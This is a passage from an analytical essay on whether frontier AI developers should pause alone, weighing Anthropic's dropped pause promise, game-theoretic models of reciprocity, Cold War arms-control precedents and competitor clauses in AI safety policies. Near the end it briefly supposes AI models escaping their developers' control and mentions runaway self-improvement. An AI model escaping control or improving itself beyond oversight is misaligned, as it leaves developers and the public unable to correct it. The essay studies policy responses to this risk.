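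Karnofsky thinks a company that paused alone would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He also thinks it would lose influence, because the leader of a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. Anthropic's experience partly supports him. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't show that the risk was low, but even a large laboratory trial didn't show that the risk was high. A company that stopped on such evidence might persuade few politicians to act.

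Williams and Freund think a pause would have been credible evidence that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and that it might have prompted others to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then defends releasing the model would have much less effect. Anthropic's November delay doesn't settle whether they are right, because it was short and did not follow an alarming discovery.

That delay did show that a pause needn't stop safety work. Besides reassigning staff, Anthropic trained sensitive models on isolated computers and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). These steps make Anthropic's models harder to steal whether or not OpenAI waits. A halt of several weeks evidently doesn't deprive Anthropic of the access and expertise it needs for safety research, though a halt of several years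 might well do so.

The premises suggest that a lone pause *could* make things worse, but they don't show that every promise to pause is a mistake. The old policy already had an exception for dangerous competitors. At first it covered only extreme emergencies, but the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic could have waited until it needed that exception.

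Karnofsky gives another reason for removing the promise, which doesn't depend on rivals. He thinks it is very hard to specify in advance when a pause would be wise. The old policy also seemed to require a level of protection against state-backed thieves that Anthropic couldn't reach in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND calls the highest standard of security for AI models "currently not possible". A company facing such a requirement has a reason to deny that its model has crossed the threshold at which it applies, which would make its risk assessments less honest.

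Williams and Freund accept much of this. They compare three options: keeping the promise and actually pausing, keeping it and invoking the exception, or dropping it openly and publishing more about the risks. They prefer the last, partly because a company that relied on the exception would have an incentive to make the extra risk look small. But they also suggest promises that would have burdened Anthropic relatively little, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing very capable models.

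A promise of a short pause would also have avoided most of Karnofsky's objections. For example, Anthropic could have promised to wait up to six weeks for missing safeguards and then review the decision. Nine months after saying it couldn't commit to pausing alone, it delayed its next model on its own for at least six weeks. The argument for version 3.0 is strong against an open-ended pause but gives little reason to reject a limited one.

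### Whether the promise still binds

Even if Anthropic was right about the effects of pausing alone, critics can still object that it broke its word. Suppose Ada had promised the children's parents that she would pull out anyone who fell into the pond, whatever the other swimmers did. Ben's leaving might affect how much a stranger owes the children, but Ada's promise already covered the possibility that someone like Ben would leave.

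Whether pausing alone would help is a separate question from whether a developer owes it to the public, and from whether a developer that promised to do it must still keep that promise. A pause could help and still require a greater sacrifice than anyone has a duty to make. A company might owe the public a pause even if it had never promised one. And someone can be bound by a promise even when the promised action turns out to be less useful than expected, since few people would rely on promises if those who made them could drop them whenever they changed their minds about the benefits.

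Accounts differ on how firm Anthropic's promise was. Williams and Freund quote the company's earlier description of its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. They point out that an exception in a footnote made the commitment conditional in principle, but that Anthropic let many people believe the pause was binding. Semafor quotes a board member who contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". One critic says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy did tie the company to a mast.

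Critics say that people chose jobs, supported the company and argued for similar policies because they believed its promise to stop when AI became dangerous enough. Some of them had also debated whether to rely on such promises or press governments for an immediate slowdown. Those who chose to rely on the promises can't get the intervening years back.

Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what and who relied on it. He says he always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally and would never have agreed to limit revisions to its details. He also denies that Anthropic can change its promises whenever it likes, because he began pushing for this revision in February 2025 and it took a year. But he wishes the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

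The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that, roughly, someone who deliberately gives others an assurance they want must keep it unless they release her or she has a special justification. Competition isn't a very good justification here, because Anthropic foresaw it and wrote an exception for it in a footnote. That footnote weakens the critics' case, at least for people who had read it. The critics' case is strongest where employees gave a firmer assurance in private than the company had given in writing.

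Anthropic gave notice before it reached the higher thresholds, which reduced the harm. If Ada tells the parents on Monday that she can no longer promise to watch the pond, they can hire a lifeguard before the children go swimming on Saturday. Anthropic's employees could look for other jobs, and governments could stop counting on the company to restrain itself. But people who gave something up because they relied on a promise may deserve more than notice. Williams and Freund argue that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation, and that it seemed to be doing less than its own reasoning required.

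The loss of trust also matters to Anthropic's argument about influence, because a company that stays in the race to influence others loses part of the benefit if the people who care most about safety stop believing it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and an employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them. Their main concern was AI that builds its own successors, so the broken promise wasn't the only cause.

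### Adding to the danger

Ada and Ben found the children already in the water, but frontier developers help to create the danger, so comparing them to rescuers is too generous. If Ada's own boat had knocked a child into the pond, she couldn't describe saving that child as doing Ben's share. Likewise, a developer that stops a dangerous training run is mainly avoiding a risk it would have created itself.

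A developer might therefore be excused for not stopping, because stopping alone would be ruinous or useless, but not for making its own work more dangerous, such as by weakening its safeguards merely because a competitor has weaker ones. Version 3.0 partly follows this distinction. Anthropic kept its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons regardless of what rivals do, and dropped only its promise of stronger ones. But it can also proceed with a high-risk model if it judges that the model adds relatively little to the danger from other developers' models.

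Many moral philosophers, including Philippa Foot, have held that the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them. James Rachels disputed this in 1975 by comparing two men who each want their young cousin dead for an inheritance. One drowns the boy in the bath, while the other plans to do the same but finds him already drowning and watches him die. Rachels thought the second man was no better than the first. Shelly Kagan also rejected the distinction in *The Limits of Morality* (1989). If they are right, only the total danger matters, and a developer may create some itself if doing so prevents a rival from creating more.

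That would answer this objection to Anthropic's argument, but only if the argument's premises about rivals were true. Anyone who accepts the stricter duty not to harm would first ask Anthropic to justify the risk from its own models, even if OpenAI's models posed a greater risk.

Amodei seems to accept some limit that doesn't depend on rivals. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", and did not make this conditional on what OpenAI or China would do. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would find out in time, or why he would then stop.

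## Reciprocity: how a first step can be answered

A developer that stops first can watch what its rivals do and then decide whether to resume. *Reciprocity* means responding to a rival's restraint with restraint, and ending one's own if the rival shows none. It can't help in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but rivals usually meet many times, so each can base its next move on the other's last one.

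### Tit for tat

The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested this idea with computer tournaments, described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Game theorists sent him programs that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Anatol Rapoport's *tit for tat*, the simplest of the 14 entries, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries. He received 62, many designed with the first result in mind, and tit for tat won again.

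Tit for tat never outscores its opponent in a match, because it never races first. It won on total points by steadily earning 3 points a round with other cooperative programs, while the more aggressive programs reduced each other to 1 point a round.

Tit for tat's success depends on how much the players care about later rounds, which the *discount factor* measures. At 0.8, a payoff in the next round counts for 80 percent of the same payoff now, and one in the round after that counts for 64 percent. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player facing tit for tat does best by holding back every round if the discount factor is at least two-thirds. Below that, the player does better by cheating every other round.

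Mistakes can also start feuds. If A wrongly believes that B raced, A retaliates, B copies the retaliation, and the two can go on punishing each other in turn. Axelrod suggested making each retaliation slightly weaker than the provocation, so that such feuds die out.

Companies that are already racing face a more basic difficulty. If two companies each copy the other's last move, they will keep racing forever, even though both are willing to cooperate. To end the race, one of them has to hold back before the other has given it any reason to.

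### When opening with restraint pays

Suppose A and B have both been racing. A thinks B is either a copier, which repeats A's last move, or a pure racer, which never holds back. A can hold back for two rounds and then keep doing so only if B held back in round 2. A needs two rounds because B can't copy A's first step until round 2, and A has to choose its second move before it sees B's reply. The totals below use a discount factor of 0.8.

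| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Each later round | Total value to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A opens, B is a copier | 0 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| A opens, B always races | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.2 |
| A never opens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

A gains 7 by opening if B is a copier and loses 1.8 if B is not. If *q* is the probability that B is a copier, opening is worth 12*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*), which is more than the 5 A gets by not opening when *q* is above about 20 percent. A should therefore open even if it thinks B probably won't respond, as long as *q* is above that threshold.

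A could lose less from the test by racing again in round 2 while it waits for B's answer. That lowers the required probability to 13 percent, but only because a mechanical copier goes back to holding back once A does. A real company that answered a rival's restraint and was immediately cheated would probably be less forgiving.

The 20 percent figure is low because A can receive the 3s for many rounds. With a discount factor of *δ*, the required probability is (1 − *δ*²) / [*δ*(3 − *δ*)]. Later rounds count for less if somebody might win the race for good, because those rounds may never take place. For example, one developer might automate its research and pull too far ahead to be caught. If each round has a 25 percent chance of being the last, *δ* falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the required probability rises to 44 percent. With a 50 percent chance, it rises to 81 percent. Once *δ* is below one-third,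 A does worse by opening even if B is certain to copy.

This still understates the problem, because it ignores any effect of opening on who wins. A developer that held back for two rounds would be more likely to lose a decisive finish, so it would need more confidence in its rival than these figures imply. At 0.6, *δ* is also below Axelrod's two-thirds, so A would be tempted to cheat a cooperative B later.

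Faster information helps because it shortens each round, which lasts as long as a rival needs to notice a step and respond to it. If *δ* is 0.8 over six months, it is about 0.89 over three months. Halving the response time therefore cuts the required probability from 20 to about 11 percent, with nothing else about the rivals changed.

### Osgood's small steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a more cautious way to open in 1962, in *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it *graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction*, or GRIT, and meant it for the United States and the Soviet Union. It works roughly like this:

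1. Announce publicly that a series of steps is coming and that its purpose is to reduce tension.
2. Take a step small enough to be safe if the rival exploits it, but clear enough that the rival can confirm it happened.
3. Invite the rival to reply in some form, without insisting on an identical step.
4. Keep enough weapons to deter or resist an attack throughout.
5. Take a bigger step if the rival replies. If the rival takes advantage instead, respond in proportion and leave the offer open.

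Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes further rules from the book. The steps should span different fields, such as science, trade and weapons, and the rival shouldn't be able to predict the next one. They should continue for a considerable time even without a reply. This is the main difference from tit for tat, which stops cooperating after one unanswered round. Osgood expected an enemy to dismiss the first few steps as tricks.

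Small first steps are attractive under the payoffs above. Suppose the race covers ten projects of equal size and A holds back on only one of them. If B ignores this for two rounds, A loses 0.18 instead of 1.8. If B copies it, A can hold back on the other nine from round 3. The required probability falls from 20 percent to about 4 percent. This assumes that a rival who copies a small step would also copy a large one, but a company might match a competitor's new safety report and still refuse to match a pause.

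Psychologists tested parts of GRIT in the laboratory, often with a simulated, scripted opponent. *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation* (Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner, 1976) describes an experiment in which 60 women could threaten an opponent with a ten-point penalty. When they imposed it, the opponent took 0, 5, 10 or 20 points in return, then began sending honest promises to cooperate. Subjects who had lost an equal 10 points responded to the first promises more cooperatively than those who had lost 5 or 20. This supports Osgood's rule about proportion. It counts slightly against Axelrod's suggestion of a milder reply, although Axelrod was worried about mistakes and these penalties were deliberate.

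Another experiment used GRIT against subjects who chose second and could therefore safely exploit each cooperative move. They still cooperated more than a control group, and continued to do so after the simulated player stopped retaliating. In *Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Dependence*, Yamagishi, Kanazawa and colleagues let players decide how much to entrust to their partners in each round. Cooperation sometimes reached about 95 percent, higher than in comparable standard versions of the game. People seem to build trust more easily when they can start with small stakes. However, the stakes in these experiments were far smaller than those that companies or countries face.

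### Who follows a leader

The opening calculation depends on how many people are copiers. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) estimated this in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* Their subjects played a public goods game once, in groups of four, with 20 tokens each. Each subject stated in advance how much they would give for every possible average gift by the other three. Half were *conditional cooperators*, who gave more when others gave more. About a third gave nothing, regardless of what the others gave.

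Fifty percent is well above the 20 percent threshold, but a developer usually has several rivals. If a third of players are free riders, three randomly chosen rivals will include at least one about 70 percent of the time. The typical conditional cooperator also gave somewhat less than the others' average. If everyone does that repeatedly, contributions gradually fall even though most people are willing to cooperate.

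A leader can slow this decline by giving first where everyone can see it. *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments* (Güth, Levati and colleagues, 2006) found that groups with a leader contributed more than groups in which everyone gave at once, especially when the leader could exclude members. Rivas and Sutter found that contributions did not rise if the "leader" gave last, so the effect seems to come from the example rather than from taking turns. Leaders who emerged from within the group were also more effective than leaders the experimenters appointed. Other studies found only weak effects.

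Leaders often end up with less than followers, because they usually give more and everyone receives the same amount from the pot. A leader who gives five tokens more than a follower ends up five tokens poorer than that follower.

Whether a leader gains by leading depends on how strongly the others respond. In a game with Fischbacher and colleagues' payoffs, each token in the pot returns 0.4 to each of the four players, so an extra token costs the leader 0.6. If each of the three followers responds by adding half a token, she gets 0.6 back and breaks even. If they add less, she loses money while the others gain.

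This probably helps explain why only a minority of Güth and colleagues' groups managed to install a leader when they could choose whether to have one, even though groups with leaders earned much more overall.

### Two answered steps

On June 10, 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. Five days later, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within ten days of the speech, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. By July 25, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, they and Britain had agreed on a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in outer space. Russia Matters reports that in the following months both sides announced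 cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear material for weapons, and each pulled some troops back from the front lines in Central Europe.

This looks like a textbook success for GRIT, and the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) says Kennedy knew Osgood's book. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he had not heard of GRIT until much later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

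It is also hard to know how much the halt achieved. Time's *Foreign Relations* reported that the same speech announced high-level talks on a test ban in Moscow that July, so the governments had already agreed to negotiate. The magazine editor Norman Cousins had been a go-between for the two leaders, according to American University's *Norman Cousins*. The missile crisis had frightened both leaders. The treaty let both sides continue testing underground, so neither gave up much.

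The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued that the exchange stalled that autumn because it was working too well. The Soviet Union began to offer steps of its own, which Washington had to answer or openly refuse. West Germany objected, and an election was approaching. The Belfer Center article disputes part of this account, because further initiatives followed under President Lyndon Johnson.

Washington took another first step on September 27, 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove similar weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He said he would do this whatever Moscow did, but invited it to take parallel steps. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced a list that matched Bush's on most points and went beyond it on some. Bush and the new Russian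 president, Boris Yeltsin, exchanged further cuts in January 1992. Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* reports that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, its largest reduction in so short a time.

Each side had its own strong reasons to make these cuts. After the failed coup against Gorbachev in August, Bush's advisers feared that Moscow might lose control of its weapons. The US Navy already wanted to get rid of some of its nuclear missiles, and both governments needed to save money. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, cite a Soviet estimate that Gorbachev's measures would save 11 billion roubles. Sokov and Potter found that Moscow replied for much the same reasons that Washington had for starting.

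Gorbachev might therefore have made some of these cuts without Bush. But he had to persuade senior officials who doubted that the American offer was genuine, and a concrete first step presumably helped him. Who went first is also debatable, since Bush was taking up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier, according to the National Security Archive (2016).

### The moratorium that Washington did not join

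The United States had not matched Gorbachev's own first step. In July 1985, four months after taking power, he announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from August 6. He extended the moratorium repeatedly, and it lasted about 19 months. The United States carried out more than 20 tests in that time.

American officials had several reasons to refuse to join the moratorium. Khrushchev had suspended testing in 1958 and abruptly resumed three years later, and they did not want to be fooled again. Some believed that the Soviet Union had tested unusually often just before the moratorium. President Ronald Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had finished their tests and that joining them would stop the United States from catching up. His government was developing a new generation of nuclear weapons and a missile defence system, and he concluded that the United States had to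 keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons.

The announcement also looked like propaganda. Gorbachev had written to Reagan only a day before he went public. FBIS Trends (1986), an American government analysis, interpreted one extension as aimed mainly at Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States.

Concerns about verification do not fully explain why the United States refused to join the testing halt. In December 1985 Gorbachev offered to let American inspectors into the Soviet Union if the United States joined. Time reported that the administration suddenly began to listen, but the United States continued testing.

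The Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing became hard to defend in Moscow as the United States kept testing. In a December 1986 statement, the Soviet Union counted 24 American tests and said it could not "show unilateral restraint indefinitely" (Los Angeles Times (1986)). An internal memorandum from that month, reproduced in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), proposed resuming tests. Moscow ended its moratorium after the United States tested again in February 1987.

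Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium still did some good. It revived discussion of limits on testing, and experts from the two countries met six times between July 1986 and July 1987. In 1988 the two countries jointly measured each other's tests, and in 1990 they ratified two treaties from the 1970s. Gorbachev's willingness to continue without a reply may also have reduced Western suspicion. This is plausible, but relations were improving for many other reasons.

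In his reply to Bush in October 1991, Gorbachev announced another unilateral halt to testing, this time for a year. It prompted members of Congress from both parties to propose an American halt, which Bush signed into law in October 1992. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since. Gorbachev took much the same step twice and got opposite responses, so the difference was probably due more to changes in Washington than to the step itself.

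### A public treaty and a secret programme

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work to defence, without asking the Soviet Union to do anything first. The United States then destroyed its stocks, converted its facilities to other uses and invited the Soviet health minister to visit one of them.

Moscow's public reply was encouraging. The Soviets had insisted on a single treaty covering chemical and biological weapons, but by 1971 they had accepted a separate ban on biological weapons. That August, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972.

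The Soviet leadership was secretly doing the opposite. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to start a huge new programme to between 1969 and 1971. The programme ran for about 20 years, in violation of the treaty. Outsiders began to learn about it in 1989, and Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. In the opening-move calculation, A finds out whether B is a copier after two rounds, but here it took two decades.

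American restraint doesn't seem to have caused the Soviet programme's expansion. The archives remain closed, so Zilinskas partly relies on inference, but he thinks several groups wanted the programme for their own reasons. Leading biologists had fallen far behind the West and learned that the government would pay for modern genetics if they presented it as a weapon. Generals wanted any technology the Americans might have, and the leadership expected to be able to keep the work secret. Nixon's decision may even have helped the Soviet officers who thought biological weapons were useless, but those officers lost the argument.

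Many Soviet officials also did not believe that the American programme had ended. Supporters of the Soviet programme probably argued that the United States had moved its work to companies and universities. Washington had encouraged such beliefs in the late 1960s with a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret biological weapons programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake". Spreading rumours of one's own cheating gives a rival reason not to copy one's restraint.

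The United States lost little militarily by going first, because its advisers thought biological weapons were unreliable and it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. But the Soviet programme still put the world at risk.

### Why some rivals answered

| First step | The rival's answer | Could the rival check the step? | What a matching step would have cost the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| US halt to atmospheric tests, 1963 | A treaty within seven weeks | Yes, from a distance | Little, since underground tests continued |
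| US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | A treaty in public, a larger programme in secret | Only partly | A programme that generals and scientists wanted |
| Soviet halt to all tests, 1985 | None directly, but later talks | Partly, with inspections on offer | Tests for a new generation of weapons |
| US nuclear cuts, 1991 | Similar cuts in eight days | Not reliably | Little, and it would save money |

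The last column fits the outcomes best. Governments replied when matching the first step meant giving up little, or when they already wanted to take the matching step. Bidgood and Revill similarly suggest that unilateral steps work better once weapons development has levelled off on both sides. The successful first steps seem to have reassured rivals who were already willing to cooperate, and there is little sign that they changed what unwilling rivals wanted.

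Verification matters less than one might expect for getting an initial answer. Corin notes in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that the pledges of 1991 were neither legally binding nor verifiable. Moscow still answered Bush in eight days. The biological weapons case suggests that verification matters more afterwards, when each side needs to know whether the other's answer is real.

Bidgood and Revill also advise countries that want a reply to take steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, because these prove that they are serious. Osgood wanted early steps to be reversible and to require little sacrifice. The four cases don't settle this disagreement. Kennedy's halt was easy to reverse and received a reply, while Gorbachev's moratorium put the Soviet Union at a growing military disadvantage for 19 months and received none. A sacrifice may convince a rival that the first mover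 is sincere, but the rival may still prefer to exploit the first mover's restraint.

Trust and presentation probably mattered too. Bush had known Gorbachev since 1985, and their governments had just cooperated against Iraq. Bush sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him before the televised speech, but all on the same day, so Gorbachev got even less notice than he had given Reagan. Their good relationship seems a better explanation than the order of the messages. Trust, low costs and finished weapons programmes were all present in 1991, and there are too few cases to measure how much each contributed.

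Frontier developers are closer to Washington's position in 1985 than to Moscow's in 1991, because their technology is still advancing quickly and a matching pause would interrupt work they badly want to finish. A developer that wants its rivals to reciprocate soon would do better to start with a step they already partly want to take, such as protecting model weights from theft, than with a long halt to training.

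## Commitments that depend on what rivals do

A rival is more likely to reciprocate a developer's first step if it knows what it will get in return. The developer can tell it in advance by making a *conditional commitment*, a promise to act that takes effect or lapses depending on what rivals do. Some of these commitments raise safety standards, while others allow them to fall.

| Form | What triggers it | Effect on restraint | Example |
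|---|---|---|---|
| "I will if you will" | Rivals hold back | More | Anthropic's statement in June 2026 that it expected to pause if other frontier developers verifiably did |
| "I will once enough others have joined" | The number of participants reaches a set figure | More | A treaty that enters into force after a fixed number of countries ratify it |
| "I may do less if you do less" | A rival has weaker safeguards | Less | Passages in several AI companies' safety policies |

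### Levels 9, 7 and 4

Suppose companies A, B and C have safeguards at levels 9, 7 and 4. Each level costs the company that provides it $3 million and is worth $2 million to each of the three, because an accident at one would hurt them all. The levels add up to 20, so each company gains $40 million before paying for its own safeguards. The table shows each company's net benefit in millions of dollars.

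| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 9, 7 and 4 | 13 | 19 | 28 |
| A falls to 4 | 18 | 9 | 18 |
| B falls to 4 as well | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| All three at 9 | 27 | 27 | 27 |

If A and B have each reserved the right to fall to the lowest rival's level, A gains $5 million by doing so, and B then gains $3 million by following. Each step benefits the company that takes it, but together they leave all three companies worse off than at the start.

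Now suppose that each company proposes a level and all three must adopt the lowest proposal. If C raises its proposal from 4 to 5, it pays another $3 million, but A and B must also move up one level, and the three extra levels together are worth $6 million to C. C therefore has a reason to keep raising its proposal until it matches the next-lowest one. A takes no risk by proposing 9, because if C proposes 4, A pays only for 4.

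The lowest level decides the outcome under both rules, but only the second assures C that A and B will match it if it improves, because they have already agreed to. Under the first, A and B may not raise their levels again, since they may have spent the money on something else by then.

C does best, with $28 million, when A and B keep strong safeguards whatever it does. If C expected them to stay at 9 and 7 without it, it would rather stay out of an agreement. A and B may therefore have to threaten to weaken their safeguards unless C joins. That threat is awkward for companies that care about safety, because carrying it out would harm the public.

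Requiring a minimum number of participants can replace that threat. Suppose the companies consider adding one level each. If only two do it, each pays $3 million and receives $4 million. The third would gain $3 million by joining them but $4 million by staying out, so it stays out. If the promise takes effect only when all three have joined, staying out earns nothing, so the third company joins. But a single company that doesn't believe in the danger can then block the other two, even though each would have gained $1 million by going ahead without it.

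### Negotiating one number

The physicist David MacKay and the economists Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft proposed the lowest-proposal rule for climate talks in *Price Carbon: I Will If You Will* (2015). They wanted countries to negotiate a common minimum carbon price instead of each pledging its own cut. The same reasoning applies to the public goods game with ten players and a tripled pot. A player who pays in a dollar alone gets 30 cents back. If everyone must pay the lowest amount that anyone pledges, and that amount rises by a dollar, each player pays in one more dollar and gets $3 back.

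Klaus Schmidt and Ockenfels tested the idea in the laboratory in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (2021). Their subjects negotiated over contributions to a public good, had different costs and benefits, and were free to stay out. Those who negotiated one uniform commitment cooperated more than those who made individual commitments, as countries do under the Paris Agreement, and more than those who tried to agree on a tailored commitment for each party, as governments did in the Kyoto Protocol. The uniform commitment did better with or without outside enforcement, but it gained the most from enforcement.

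That last result matters for AI developers because there is nobody to enforce a promise between an American company and a Chinese one. Large differences between the parties also make agreement harder. If each level cost C $7 million instead of $3 million, raising the common level by one would lose C $1 million, so C would refuse to raise its proposal. A and B could do more on their own, but the agreement wouldn't oblige them to.

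A carbon price also means much the same thing everywhere, whereas safeguards against theft, misuse and deception can't be reduced to a single number. Developers would need something simpler to negotiate over, such as a waiting period. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research. Three companies could adopt the longest wait they would all accept, and inspectors could check the dates.

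### What the companies have written

A *competitor clause* is a passage in a company's safety policy that changes the company's obligations depending on what rival developers do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 organisations with published safety policies. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) stated or implied that they judged their own risk partly against competitors' models.

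Until February 2026, Anthropic's clause was its old exception for dangerous competitors, which only pointed down. If it lowered its safeguards under that exception, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. When it dropped its general promise to pause, it also replaced this clause. The new one, an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", first appeared in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, it covers three situations:

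- **Anthropic is in the lead.** If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it does, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall precautions, and delay if necessary.
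- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do as well, but it doesn't promise to delay anything.

The first promise lets Anthropic use its lead for safety without falling behind. The second applies only if every serious rival takes part. In the example, A would have to show extra restraint if it were far ahead, or if B and C were both at 9. In a close race with A at 9, B at 7 and C at 4, neither promise would require anything extra of A.

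That gap covers the situation Anthropic is probably in. The company counts a model as highly capable once the model passes its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic meets that threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models. The first two promises could therefore apply now. But with the leading American companies only a few months apart, Anthropic could hardly show that no rival will soon catch up, and it has no strong evidence that all its rivals are careful.

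Anthropic has changed the policy four times since February, and two of the revisions affect these promises. In April it added that it might pause even if none of the three situations applied, and that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Its November delay was such a case if neither of the first two promises applied. In July it narrowed the research threshold, which no longer counts as crossed if AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace of progress is constant or slowing. Anthropic made this change because it wants to identify the start of runaway self-improvement. However, the first two promises depend on the same threshold, so this technical revision also changed when Anthropic must respond to its competitors.

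The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards in response to a competitor, but only under several conditions. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the competitor has released or developed a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Relaxing its own safeguards must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must say publicly what it is doing. It must also stay more protective than the competitor and share information to show this. In the example, A and B would stop at 5 instead of 4. If C later fell to 3, they could go to 4.

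Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy allows weaker protection of a model's weights if the model can do little more than less secure, publicly available models. In February 2025, the company had gone further, writing that its adoption of the policy's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It later removed that line but still wrote that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry uses them.

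According to Williams and colleagues, Meta's 2025 policy treated a model as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, the policy would treat neither of two equally dangerous models as critical, because the same catastrophe could occur with the other.

The clauses also differ in what happens when a company can't find out what its rivals are doing. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards up, while Anthropic's first two promises don't take effect and it is left with its ordinary plans. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its situations applies and will have to use its judgement. Secrecy in the industry is therefore more likely to keep OpenAI's safeguards in place than to bring Anthropic's extra ones into force.

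### Why each step down can look harmless

The companies say they include these clauses because safeguards on one model do little good when an equally capable model lacks them. OpenAI wrote that a careless rival would limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could reduce risk. Anthropic's old policy described the extra risk from relaxing its safeguards as "small". Williams and colleagues think cost is probably another reason, though no company's policy mentions it.

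The stated reason is strongest for theft and for misuse, which is mostly a weakest-link problem. If anyone can download an equally capable model, a company protects very little by guarding its own weights from theft.

Even there, Williams and colleagues point out that the argument depends on several conditions. A terrorist has to know that the less protected model is capable enough and be able to switch to it easily. He might instead stick with a more famous model he already uses, in which case weaker safeguards on that model help him. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful to him together than either alone.

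The reasoning is much weaker for accidents. If one company's chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second company that drops its safeguards exposes its own users too, and the harm grows with the number of users. The risk of losing control of a model also adds up. If one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping its developer's control and a second, independent one has the same chance, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2 percent. The danger could be greater if escaped models helped each other.

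A company also has to judge its rival correctly. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't yet determine whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a danger threshold, and it would know far less about a competitor's model. A company can easily underestimate filters and training methods that a rival keeps secret.

Even if every company judged the risk perfectly, each could still decide that a 4 percent increase in the total was too small to matter. After ten such decisions, each measured against the risk at the time, the total would be 48 percent higher. No company would have had to approve an increase that large, because each compared its own 4 percent with a risk level that already included the earlier increases. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic. They contrast it with a sudden race to the bottom, in which one company's defection leads many others to lower their safeguards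 at once.

A fixed baseline would make the gradual increase visible. If the companies compared the total risk with its level in, say, January 2025, the tenth company would see an increase of 48 percent instead of 4 percent. Someone would still have to add up the risk across the industry, and no single company can do that well or has much reason to try.

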